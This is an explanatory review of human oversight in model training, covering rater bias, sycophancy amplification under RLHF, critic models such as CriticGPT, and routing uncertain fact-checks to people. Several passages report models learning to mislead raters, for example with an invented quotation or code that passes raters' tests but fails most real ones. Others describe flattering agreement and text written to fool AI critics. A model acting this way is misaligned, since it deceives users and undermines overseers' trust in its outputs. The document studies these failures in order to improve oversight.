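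Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a website where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

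The datasets differ sharply when the user makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships. The gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. These results fit that conjecture, but an experiment is still needed to test it, because the three projects differ in many other ways and an agreeable answer may also be better written.

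Length and confidence probably mislead raters too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. It also cites a model that learned to write longer and worse answers from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The cleanest test would be to show raters two versions of an answer that make the same claims, one short and hesitant and the other long and confident.

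Cheng and colleagues ran this kind of test for warmth and found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how people rated a reply's quality. People's beliefs about the author had a larger effect. When participants read identical replies, those who thought a person had written them rated their quality about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. A developer who wants to compare human and AI answers fairly should therefore hide from raters which is which.

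Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, so nobody could have read one properly in that time. The readers were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, only a little better than chance. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and were wrong 31% of the time. Everyone doing the same task had the same time limit, so these figures combine the effects of haste and difficulty. Giving a random half of the raters an hour would separate the two effects.

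### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In that study, Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens to raters after a model has been through RLHF. They trained one model to answer the reading questions and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, because the students mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

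| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but the outputs were barely more correct. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with an invented quotation full of economic figures, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was right. In another, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clearer and its error easier to find.

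This is weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to fool people than it first seemed. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the training program had cut the reading passages to under 500 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models, which were never given the passages, could only score arguments on whether they sounded good.

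Fluri and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, this time using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model learned so little, while the decline in the original setup also depended on the older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning.

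Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, since raters often can't check long documents. That is true of many rating jobs, but a developer would normally let the model itself read the passage. Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, although they found that its training had cut off about a third of the problems. The original raters were fooled, but it is now unclear how often normal training produces models that fool people this badly. Fluri and colleagues accept that training for approval rewards misleading people, and say that this has already happened in released products trained on user feedback.

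### How training amplifies a small bias

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer has a reward about 0.2 points higher, since $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers that agree before training, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives a share $q$ after training, where

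$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward and $\beta$ is again the size of the drift penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that agreed with the false belief in 20% of its answers before training would agree in 65% afterward. With InstructGPT's value of 0.02, it would agree in more than 99.9%. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so the effect is likely to be smaller. If 55% of raters prefer the correction instead, agreement falls from 20% to about 3% with $\beta$ at 0.1.

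Shapira and colleagues show that whether training makes a model agree more or less often depends on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and that strong preferences count for more than weak ones. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in each of nine such pairs, but prefer the correction 95% of the time in a tenth, the average difference in reward favours correction. Light training would then make the model agree less often. A developer may therefore get a lot of protection against excessive agreement from a few corrections good enough that nearly every rater prefers them.

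Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, had a model produce 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, which is worrying, although correction scored higher on most. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the model agreed with more falsehoods on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and fewer on the rest.

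### Checking raters against something other than each other

The most common remedy is to mix in items with known answers, without telling raters which they are. These catch careless raters, but only after many items, because a rater who is right 75% of the time could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 of them. To find shared errors, a developer should also look at the results item by item. If most raters miss the same item, either they share a misconception or the answer key is wrong.

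Checking raters against known answers is only as reliable as those answers, which usually come from other people. Questions with known answers also tend to be ones that somebody could settle, so raters may do well on them and badly on harder work. Paying raters to match the majority is worse, because it rewards them for sharing the majority's mistakes.

Researchers can also use questions with known answers to measure how much raters favor flattery. One group of raters sees a question with a true and a false answer, and another group sees the same question and answers after the user says they believe the false one. If a larger share of the second group prefers the false answer, the user's opinion has influenced them. The same design can test whether an answer's length or confidence influences raters, but it only finds biases that somebody has thought to test.

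Another check is to insert errors into good answers, for example by multiplying a dose by ten, and count how many the raters catch. If they catch 60% of the inserted errors and also find 30 natural ones, a simple estimate is that there were 50 natural errors in total. That estimate is too low if natural errors are harder to spot, which is quite likely after training has selected for answers whose errors raters miss. Wen and colleagues saw a similar problem with an automated detector, which was almost perfect at recognising programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing at recognising errors that had emerged from their own training.

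Developers can also have people who work more slowly or know more rate a sample of the items again. They often choose items on which the raters disagreed, but shared errors are usually among the items on which raters agreed. In the earlier example with easy and hard sentences, about 6% of unanimous verdicts from five raters would be wrong, compared with 0.4% if their errors were independent. The sample should therefore include plenty of unanimous verdicts.

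A second group of raters can reveal errors that the first group made through haste or ignorance, but not errors that both groups share. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance.

Raters who secretly paste in a chatbot's answers are a particular danger because they can make the data look better. If five raters all consult the same chatbot, they will agree almost perfectly, but the developer will have only one independent opinion. Testing raters on questions with known answers may not expose them, since the chatbot may be more accurate than the raters.

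A more promising test uses questions that popular chatbots get wrong. A rater who keeps giving the same wrong answers as the chatbots deserves a closer look, though people make some of the same mistakes on their own. Developers can also block pasting, record how an answer was typed, or ask the rater to explain a judgement in a short call. A rater can get round the first two by reading a chatbot's answer on a phone and retyping it. Software that looks for machine-like prose is also easy to fool. The retail expert in Dzieza's report had a second chatbot make her text sound more human.

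None of these checks can settle a pure question of value. The psychiatrists disagreed about how often a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, so anyone writing an answer key for that question would have to choose one psychiatrist's view, and a rater's score would show only whether the rater agreed with it. The checks can show whether raters read the answers, and whether they make the same choice a month later or after hearing the other person's side of a quarrel. If raters change their minds, the developer still has to decide which of their two answers to train on.

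## Training a model to write critiques for raters

A critic is a model that writes objections to an answer, and the rater decides whether they are right. The five raters who accepted the advice to leave a six-week-old's fever until Monday might have rejected it if they had read an objection that a fever at that age needs urgent care. They could have checked that claim in a minute.

### Critiques of summaries

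In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to critique short summaries. Raters wrote questions about stories and articles, such as a request to summarise a story's setting, and then criticised the answers. One summary placed a story about a king called Steve in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story is set in a video game. The model learned by imitating tens of thousands of examples like this, without reinforcement learning.

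To test the critic, the team asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time, and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. For summaries the model wrote, unassisted raters found a flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted raters found a flaw 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9.

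A longer list of flaws could just mean that raters had clicked on false ones. To check, the team had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and record the flaw. Raters found 27% of these flaws without assistance and 45% with it. The summary writers also judged the raters' critiques, and found about the same share valid with assistance (71%) as without (73%). But assisted raters wrote more critiques, so the number of false ones per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

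This result was encouraging, but the task was easy, and raters needed ten minutes at most for a summary. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Saunders and colleagues also compared models of five sizes. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Raters found nothing wrong in over 30% of the best model's summaries and under 15% of the worst model's. Larger models were still better at criticising their own work, even counting only summaries in which people had found a flaw. If that trend holds, critics can keep up with the models they check. The team saw no strong reason why it must, and suggested that it might disappear if reinforcement learning were used on both the answers and the critiques. People's critiques were still clearly more helpful than the best model's.

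### Flaws a model can recognise but not explain

A model may give a summary a low score without being able to describe what is wrong with it. The rater then has to take the score on trust, because there is no stated flaw to check.

Saunders and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same question to measure the difference between the flaws a model recognises and the flaws it explains. In the first method, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the team kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the team kept the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model recognises more flaws than it explains.

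For summaries, the first method picked better answers, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. Among simpler tasks, recognition did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

The gap on summaries could have a fairly innocent explanation, which is that the model detects the style of a rater who often makes mistakes and predicts that the answer is flawed without identifying a particular flaw to report. The worrying explanation is that the model detects a specific error but leaves it out of its critique. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

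Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported the opposite in some cases, where models described bugs that other models had failed to recognise. The researchers trained one set of models to recognise whether someone had inserted a bug into a program, and another to write critiques. In the 10% of cases where the largest recogniser was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The score a model gives a program is therefore a poor guide to all the flaws the model could explain, and a developer who shows raters critiques of only the low-scoring programs would lose some good critiques.

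### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

The critic in that paper, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. One of the paper's examples starts with a correct program for making a list of $n$ separate empty lists. A contractor changes it so that it makes one empty list and refers to it $n$ times. The program looks fine, but adding an item to one list now adds it to all of them. The training process is as follows:

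1. The contractor inserts the bug into an answer from ChatGPT and describes it, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic three times to make sure that it misses the bug at least once. If the critic finds it every time, the contractor tries a subtler bug.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contains a trivial complaint or an invented problem, how concise it is, and how good it is overall.
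4. The team trains a reward model on the overall ratings and uses it to train the critic with RLHF.
5. When the critic is in use, a search generates many critiques of each program and picks one.

Contractors can check a critique against the inserted bug. Without a known bug, a contractor may not know whether an obscure complaint about a program is true, and can't easily tell what the critique has missed. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it contained invented problems. Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than people judged them.

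The disadvantage is that people's bugs differ from a model's. The bugs people inserted were more severe and harder to spot than the errors raters had already found in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, even though a rater might want to know about them. The team suggests training a model to insert the bugs, which would probably make them more like natural ones.

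*Beyond Imitation* (2026) applied the same idea outside programming, inserting errors into machine learning papers to test AI reviewers. Its own reviewer found the largest share of the errors, but deliberate attempts to manipulate the reviewers often worked. This could also become a problem when critics are used in training, because a model rewarded when the critic finds nothing might learn to write text that misleads the critic.

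### Bugs caught and bugs invented

In another example, CriticGPT's critique was both useful and annoying. A user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in "/safedir_old". The critique pointed out that similarly named folders could get past the check and suggested a safer method. It then criticized the function for being unable to write to files, though the user hadn't asked for that.

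McAleese and colleagues compare this trade-off to precision and recall. A critique's precision is the share of its comments that describe a real problem, and its recall is the share of the real problems it mentions. Longer critiques tend to have higher recall and lower precision.

The search in the last step controls the length. It makes the critic quote a passage of the program and comment on it, tries four versions, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. Three more rounds each add a comment to those two in four different ways, which gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques in all. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

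$$\text{selection score} = r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each of them, which the developer chooses.

Suppose a program has four real bugs and the search has produced three critiques:

| Critique | Real bugs | Invented bugs | $r$ | Score if $\lambda = 0$ | Score if $\lambda = 0.2$ | Score if $\lambda = 0.4$ |
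|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | **2.3** | 2.9 |
| Long | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | **3.2** |

With no bonus, the search picks the short critique, which has 100% precision and 25% recall. With a bonus of 0.2, it picks the medium one (67% precision, 50% recall), and with a bonus of 0.4, it picks the long one (50% precision, 75% recall).

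The long critique includes one more real bug and two more invented ones than the medium critique. It is worth using if the rater can dismiss an invented bug in a minute, but not if the rater believes it and marks down sound code. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training, because finding out would mean collecting data and training a model separately at each setting. They mostly used a setting that gave four comments per critique on average.

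### Whether CriticGPT helped people

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool it used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, during which they could run the code and look things up. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors and in more than 80% on inserted bugs.

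The 63% figure is more useful because CriticGPT had trained mainly on inserted bugs. It is still a bit misleading, since the natural errors came from answers in which a rater had already found a clear fault. The test didn't include errors that the original raters missed, which are the ones a critic is most needed for.

McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and then because they didn't know particular software libraries and some bugs were difficult. They think some people could surely beat the models. So the result compares the models with the contractors OpenAI was paying, which is probably the comparison a developer wants.

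Some contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unassisted contractors.

Assistance clearly helped the contractors find more bugs, but the case for adding contractors to CriticGPT is mixed. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they contributed mostly by removing false claims, which is useful because an invented bug in the training data can teach a model to avoid good code. The search can also remove false claims, but only by giving up real bugs, and the assisted contractors struck a better balance than any setting of the search. But skilled people are expensive, and raters didn't seem to value their edits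 much. Raters preferred assisted critiques to unassisted ones 60% of the time, slightly less than the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

Better critiques don't always help raters reach the right verdict. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed all its tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave no significant help. The team suspects that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt at each. That may well be right, and a stronger critic with more attempts might do better, but this is the kind of task for which raters most need help.

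McAleese and colleagues also never trained a chatbot on the assisted judgements. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data and therefore the model, and acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. I think CriticGPT succeeded at finding bugs but hasn't been shown to improve training.

The critic also helped find answers worth rechecking. The team ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that severely.

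The difference between 24% and 6% combines several effects. The critic chose which answers people reviewed, the critiques told them where to look, and some reviewers may have believed a false critique. Showing half of the reviewers the same answers without critiques would separate the effect of choosing the answers from the effects of the critiques. The critic is already useful, though, to a developer looking for errors that raters share.

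### What makes a critique useful

CriticGPT's rating form rewards critiques that are accurate and complete. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third criterion, that a critique should say how to fix the problem. In this project, a model described a short video, a trained expert criticised the description, and the model rewrote it. The expert revised the critique until the new description was right, so vague or mistaken critiques tended to become apparent.

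The experts had worked in fields such as film-making and game capture. About 3% of more than 600 applicants passed all six exams and then had a month of paid training. A second expert checked every critique, and experts earned bonuses for error-free work and for valid corrections.

To see which qualities mattered, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the finished critiques in different ways and trained a model on each version. One test measured how often each model picked the better of two descriptions of a video, where guessing would give 50%.

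| Critiques used in training | Picked the better description |
|---|---|
| Experts' critiques, after the second check | 89.8% |
| Experts' critiques, before the second check | 73.1% |
| Fixes removed | 67.2% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro after watching the video | 62.0% |
| A necessary correction removed | 56.6% |
| A false point added or substituted | 47.1% |

All three qualities matter, but the table doesn't establish their order of importance, since that depends on how much damage each edit did. The second row is perhaps the most useful for a developer, because it shows that even experts who had passed six exams wrote much less useful critiques before someone else checked them.

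These critiques were for training a model, and raters may need something different. A suggested fix probably helps raters too, because it makes the complaint more specific and easier to test, but Cen and colleagues didn't study that. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) goes further in the same direction, rewarding a critic only if the weakness is real, the model follows the advice, and the answer improves on that point. Adapting this for raters would require care, because a critic rewarded whenever the rater changes a verdict could learn to be persuasive, which would encourage over-reliance.

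A useful critique also puts the important problems first. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers written by people and by language models. People more often identified the deeper weaknesses and said what the authors should change, while the models' reviews were more explicitly structured. Telling a model to write like an expert could make its review sound more authoritative without improving its judgement, which is a problem for a rater who can't check every point.

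The instructions for people writing critiques in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) call for the errors that affect the final verdict and make minor ones optional. The project had first tried fixed templates, but the writers found them inflexible and burdensome.

AI can also help people improve critiques they have written. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised experiment that offered AI feedback on 20,000 reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference. About 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer. Judges found the updated reviews more informative, but a more informative review can still be wrong about the paper.

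### Learning from critiques that people have already written

Many reward models now write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train them by rewarding the right choice. This is a weak test because a model that guesses will be right half the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models often gave bad reasons for good choices. They used the HelpSteer3 data, in which raters had explained their preferences. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as the raters, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one small reward model. In one example, a model compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, judged both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. According to the human critique, the second contained historical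 errors, so rewarding the model for its choice would also reward it for missing them.

The team therefore gave the reward model extra credit when its critique made the same main points as the human one. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right but the critique doesn't match} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and the critique matches} \end{cases}$$

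where $\lambda$ is now the weight given to the critique. Another AI model decided whether the two critiques matched. On 49 examples that the team had labelled, GPT-5 mini was right about a critique's quality only 49% of the time when it judged the critique directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the main points with a human critique. The human critique works as an answer key here, much as the inserted bug did for CriticGPT's contractors.

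Few datasets contain human critiques, so the team also trained a second model to predict this extra credit where there was none to compare with. The improvement was real but modest. For a model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to get more out of the same human critiques. They trained a model to turn each comparison into a short rubric of points that a good critique should make. Another model then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If $m$ points are covered, $u$ are missing and $e$ are misstated, the critique's score is

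$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose a rubric has four points. A critique that covers two and omits two scores 4/6, or 0.67. One that covers two, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57, so getting a rubric point wrong lowers the score more than omitting it. But inventing a problem that the rubric doesn't mention doesn't lower the score, so the score measures invented problems less well than CriticGPT's form does.

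With 12,000 human critiques and 48,000 comparisons that had none, this method raised a small model's average accuracy to 69.2%, compared with 65.9% when training rewarded only the right choice. Wang and colleagues' method reached 66.3% in the same comparison, and on a larger model it did slightly worse than rewarding the choice alone. How a developer uses human critiques therefore seems to matter a lot. The new method also reduced the share of right choices that came with unreliable critiques. In the larger model, that share was 17%, compared with 26% when training did not reward the critique.

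Both teams reused critiques that people had written for HelpSteer3, and AI models did most of the judging in their tests. The experiments support using human critiques to train reward models, but they didn't test whether a rater who read the resulting critiques would make better decisions.

### Weak critics and stronger models

People will increasingly have to judge work by models that know more than they do. If a weak critic can still improve a stronger model's answers, people might be able to do the same.

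*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models as both answerer and critic. A strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone got 40% right and the strong model alone got 72%. With the weak model's critiques, the strong model got 75%, or two more problems than it did alone.

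The gains were larger when the strong model had 16 attempts at each question and got credit if any of them was right. With critiques, its score rose from 83.8% to 90.4% on difficult science questions and from 77.8% to 90.8% on a test of following instructions. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the critiques, because the team didn't test letting the model revise without one. On the instructions test, the score rose to 88.5% even when the critique was picked at random from the 16 attempts at a question and was usually about a different answer. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that good critiques give general guidance, but it could equally mean that most of the gain came from having a second try.

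When the team deliberately chose critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the score on the science questions fell to 83.3%, slightly below the score with no critique.

The team then trained the strong model to answer as if it had seen a critique. They kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, which requires knowing the correct answers. This seriously limits the method's use for scalable oversight, where nobody knows the answers in the hard cases. The gains on science questions were also unsteady, with average accuracy rising from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training, then falling to 39.3% by the end.

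*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers more direct evidence that criticising is easier than answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of the paper's questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques. As with raters, though, raw agreement can be high because one verdict is much more common. People may also miss different things than weak models do, so experiments with people are still needed to support using them as critics of stronger models.

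### Whether a critic shares the model's blind spots

Suppose a chatbot tells the parent to wait until Monday because it has learned the wrong age limit for urgent care. A critic built from the same model has probably learned the same limit, so it will find nothing wrong and will seem to the rater to confirm the answer.

A critic from the same model can still catch slips, such as a step left out of a calculation, because noticing a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. However, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error in their own output but correct the identical error when it appears as someone else's. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The models had the ability to correct these errors, since they corrected more of them when made to continue with a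 word such as "But" or "However". A simple remedy is to give the critic the answer in a new session as something to review, much as CriticGPT did.

A new session doesn't help with a model's mistaken beliefs, and the evidence is mixed on whether these make it worse at judging its own work than other models' work. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested models on finding errors in reasoning about audio recordings, and some of the best critics were noticeably worse at judging their own reasoning than other models'. *ACT as Human* (2025) found almost no such difference. GPT-4o got 30% of a set of questions about medical images wrong, making about 280 errors. When it chose which answers a person should check, it picked out 160 of those errors. Five other models choosing from the same answers picked out between 149 and 170, and a random selection picked out 85.

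Even the best critic missed about 40% of the errors, which makes that result less reassuring. If all six models missed the same ones, replacing GPT-4o with a competitor would change very little. The totals don't show how much the misses overlapped, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or basic design. A critic from another company is therefore a sensible choice, but it may be less independent than it appears.

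*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap in errors directly, on the kind of answers that the trained model can produce. This is good advice because training changes which errors remain. If raters rely on a critic, the model earns more reward for mistakes that the critic misses, so a critic whose errors looked independent of the raters' at the start may end up missing most of the errors that the raters still miss. To measure the overlap, the developer needs some answers whose faults were found without the critic, either by running the code or by asking an expert who hasn't seen the critique.

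## Choosing what the AI assistant shows and which outputs go to people

An assistant can influence a rater only through what appears on the screen, so the developer has to decide how much of its work to display. Suppose it has checked a chatbot's claim that a six-week-old with a fever of 38.5°C can wait until Monday. It could show the rater:

- the web searches it ran and a list of results
- quotations it picked out as evidence, such as a line from a children's hospital about fevers in babies under three months
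- its reasoning about what the quotations mean for the claim
- its verdict that the claim is inaccurate
- its confidence in that verdict, such as 60%
- two opposing reports, one arguing that the claim is accurate and the other that it isn't

An assistant that shows search results leaves the rater most of the work, while one that gives a verdict leaves almost none. A critique like CriticGPT's combines reasoning with a verdict. The developer also has to decide which claims people should judge, since an AI rater may already be more accurate than people on most claims.

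### Relying on the assistant too much or too little

Jain and colleagues say that raters over-rely on an assistant if they do worse than raters without it when it is wrong, and under-rely on it if they still get the answer wrong when it is right. Because the second definition compares raters with perfect accuracy, almost any assistant will produce some under-reliance.

Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the same project, pointed out that a rise in overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. If the assistant is right on a share $a$ of the items, it changes overall accuracy by

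$$\Delta = a\,g - (1 - a)\,l$$

where $g$ is how much accuracy rises on the items where the assistant is right, and $l$ is how much it falls on the items where the assistant is wrong.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which gave the right answer for 78% of the claims.

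| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than they would have by flipping a coin. Judging by the first column alone, the explanation would seem the best choice, especially since people who read it took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for those who read the passages.

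### Sending uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied both what to show raters and which items to give them. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical task was to check the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three raters with special training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the team used the majority verdict as the answer key.

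The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on people's demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average, and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 out of 33 runs gave the verdict "inaccurate", the confidence was 0.61.

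The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The majority vote of unassisted raters recruited online was right on 80.6%, so a developer who had to choose one or the other should choose the AI. But the AI was much less reliable when its runs disagreed with each other. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority.

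The team therefore used the human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest, a method called routing or hybridisation. The improvement is the share of sentences that go to people multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) = 0.146 \times 10.8 \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

Adding this to 87.7% gives 89.3%, which is what the team reported. In other words, people corrected about 30 more errors than they introduced.

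Better raters could have raised overall accuracy further, but only to 93.5% even if they were perfect. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above 0.62, so no person's verdict could correct them. Routing by confidence does not catch errors that the AI makes confidently, and these may well be the ones a developer should worry about most.

The team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the result, so the result is probably slightly better than it would be on new sentences. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the method doesn't depend on that exact number.

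Routing sentences to people helps only if the AI rater's confidence tracks its accuracy and people are more accurate than it is where its confidence is low. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model. A current model would have low confidence on different and probably harder sentences, so a developer would need to check again that people rate those more accurately than it does.

### Nine kinds of assistance

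Routing makes it harder to design a good assistant, because the sentences that people receive are the ones where the assistant is most often wrong. To test whether an assistant could still help, Jain and colleagues ran ten groups of about 72 raters at the same time. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's report. Every version of the report warned raters that it could be misleading.

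Without assistance, individual raters were right on 67.3% of the 280 uncertain sentences. They scored 71.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% where it was wrong, so the sentences the AI got wrong were also harder for people. (One caption in the paper gives the overall figure as 69.3%, but these two results are consistent with 67.3%.) The table compares the assisted groups with these figures. All the versions with evidence also included the search results.

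| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
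| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing reports | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters evidence was the only kind of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no apparent harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw evidence were right 73.3% of the time overall, and no other version produced a statistically significant improvement on the baseline of 67.3%.

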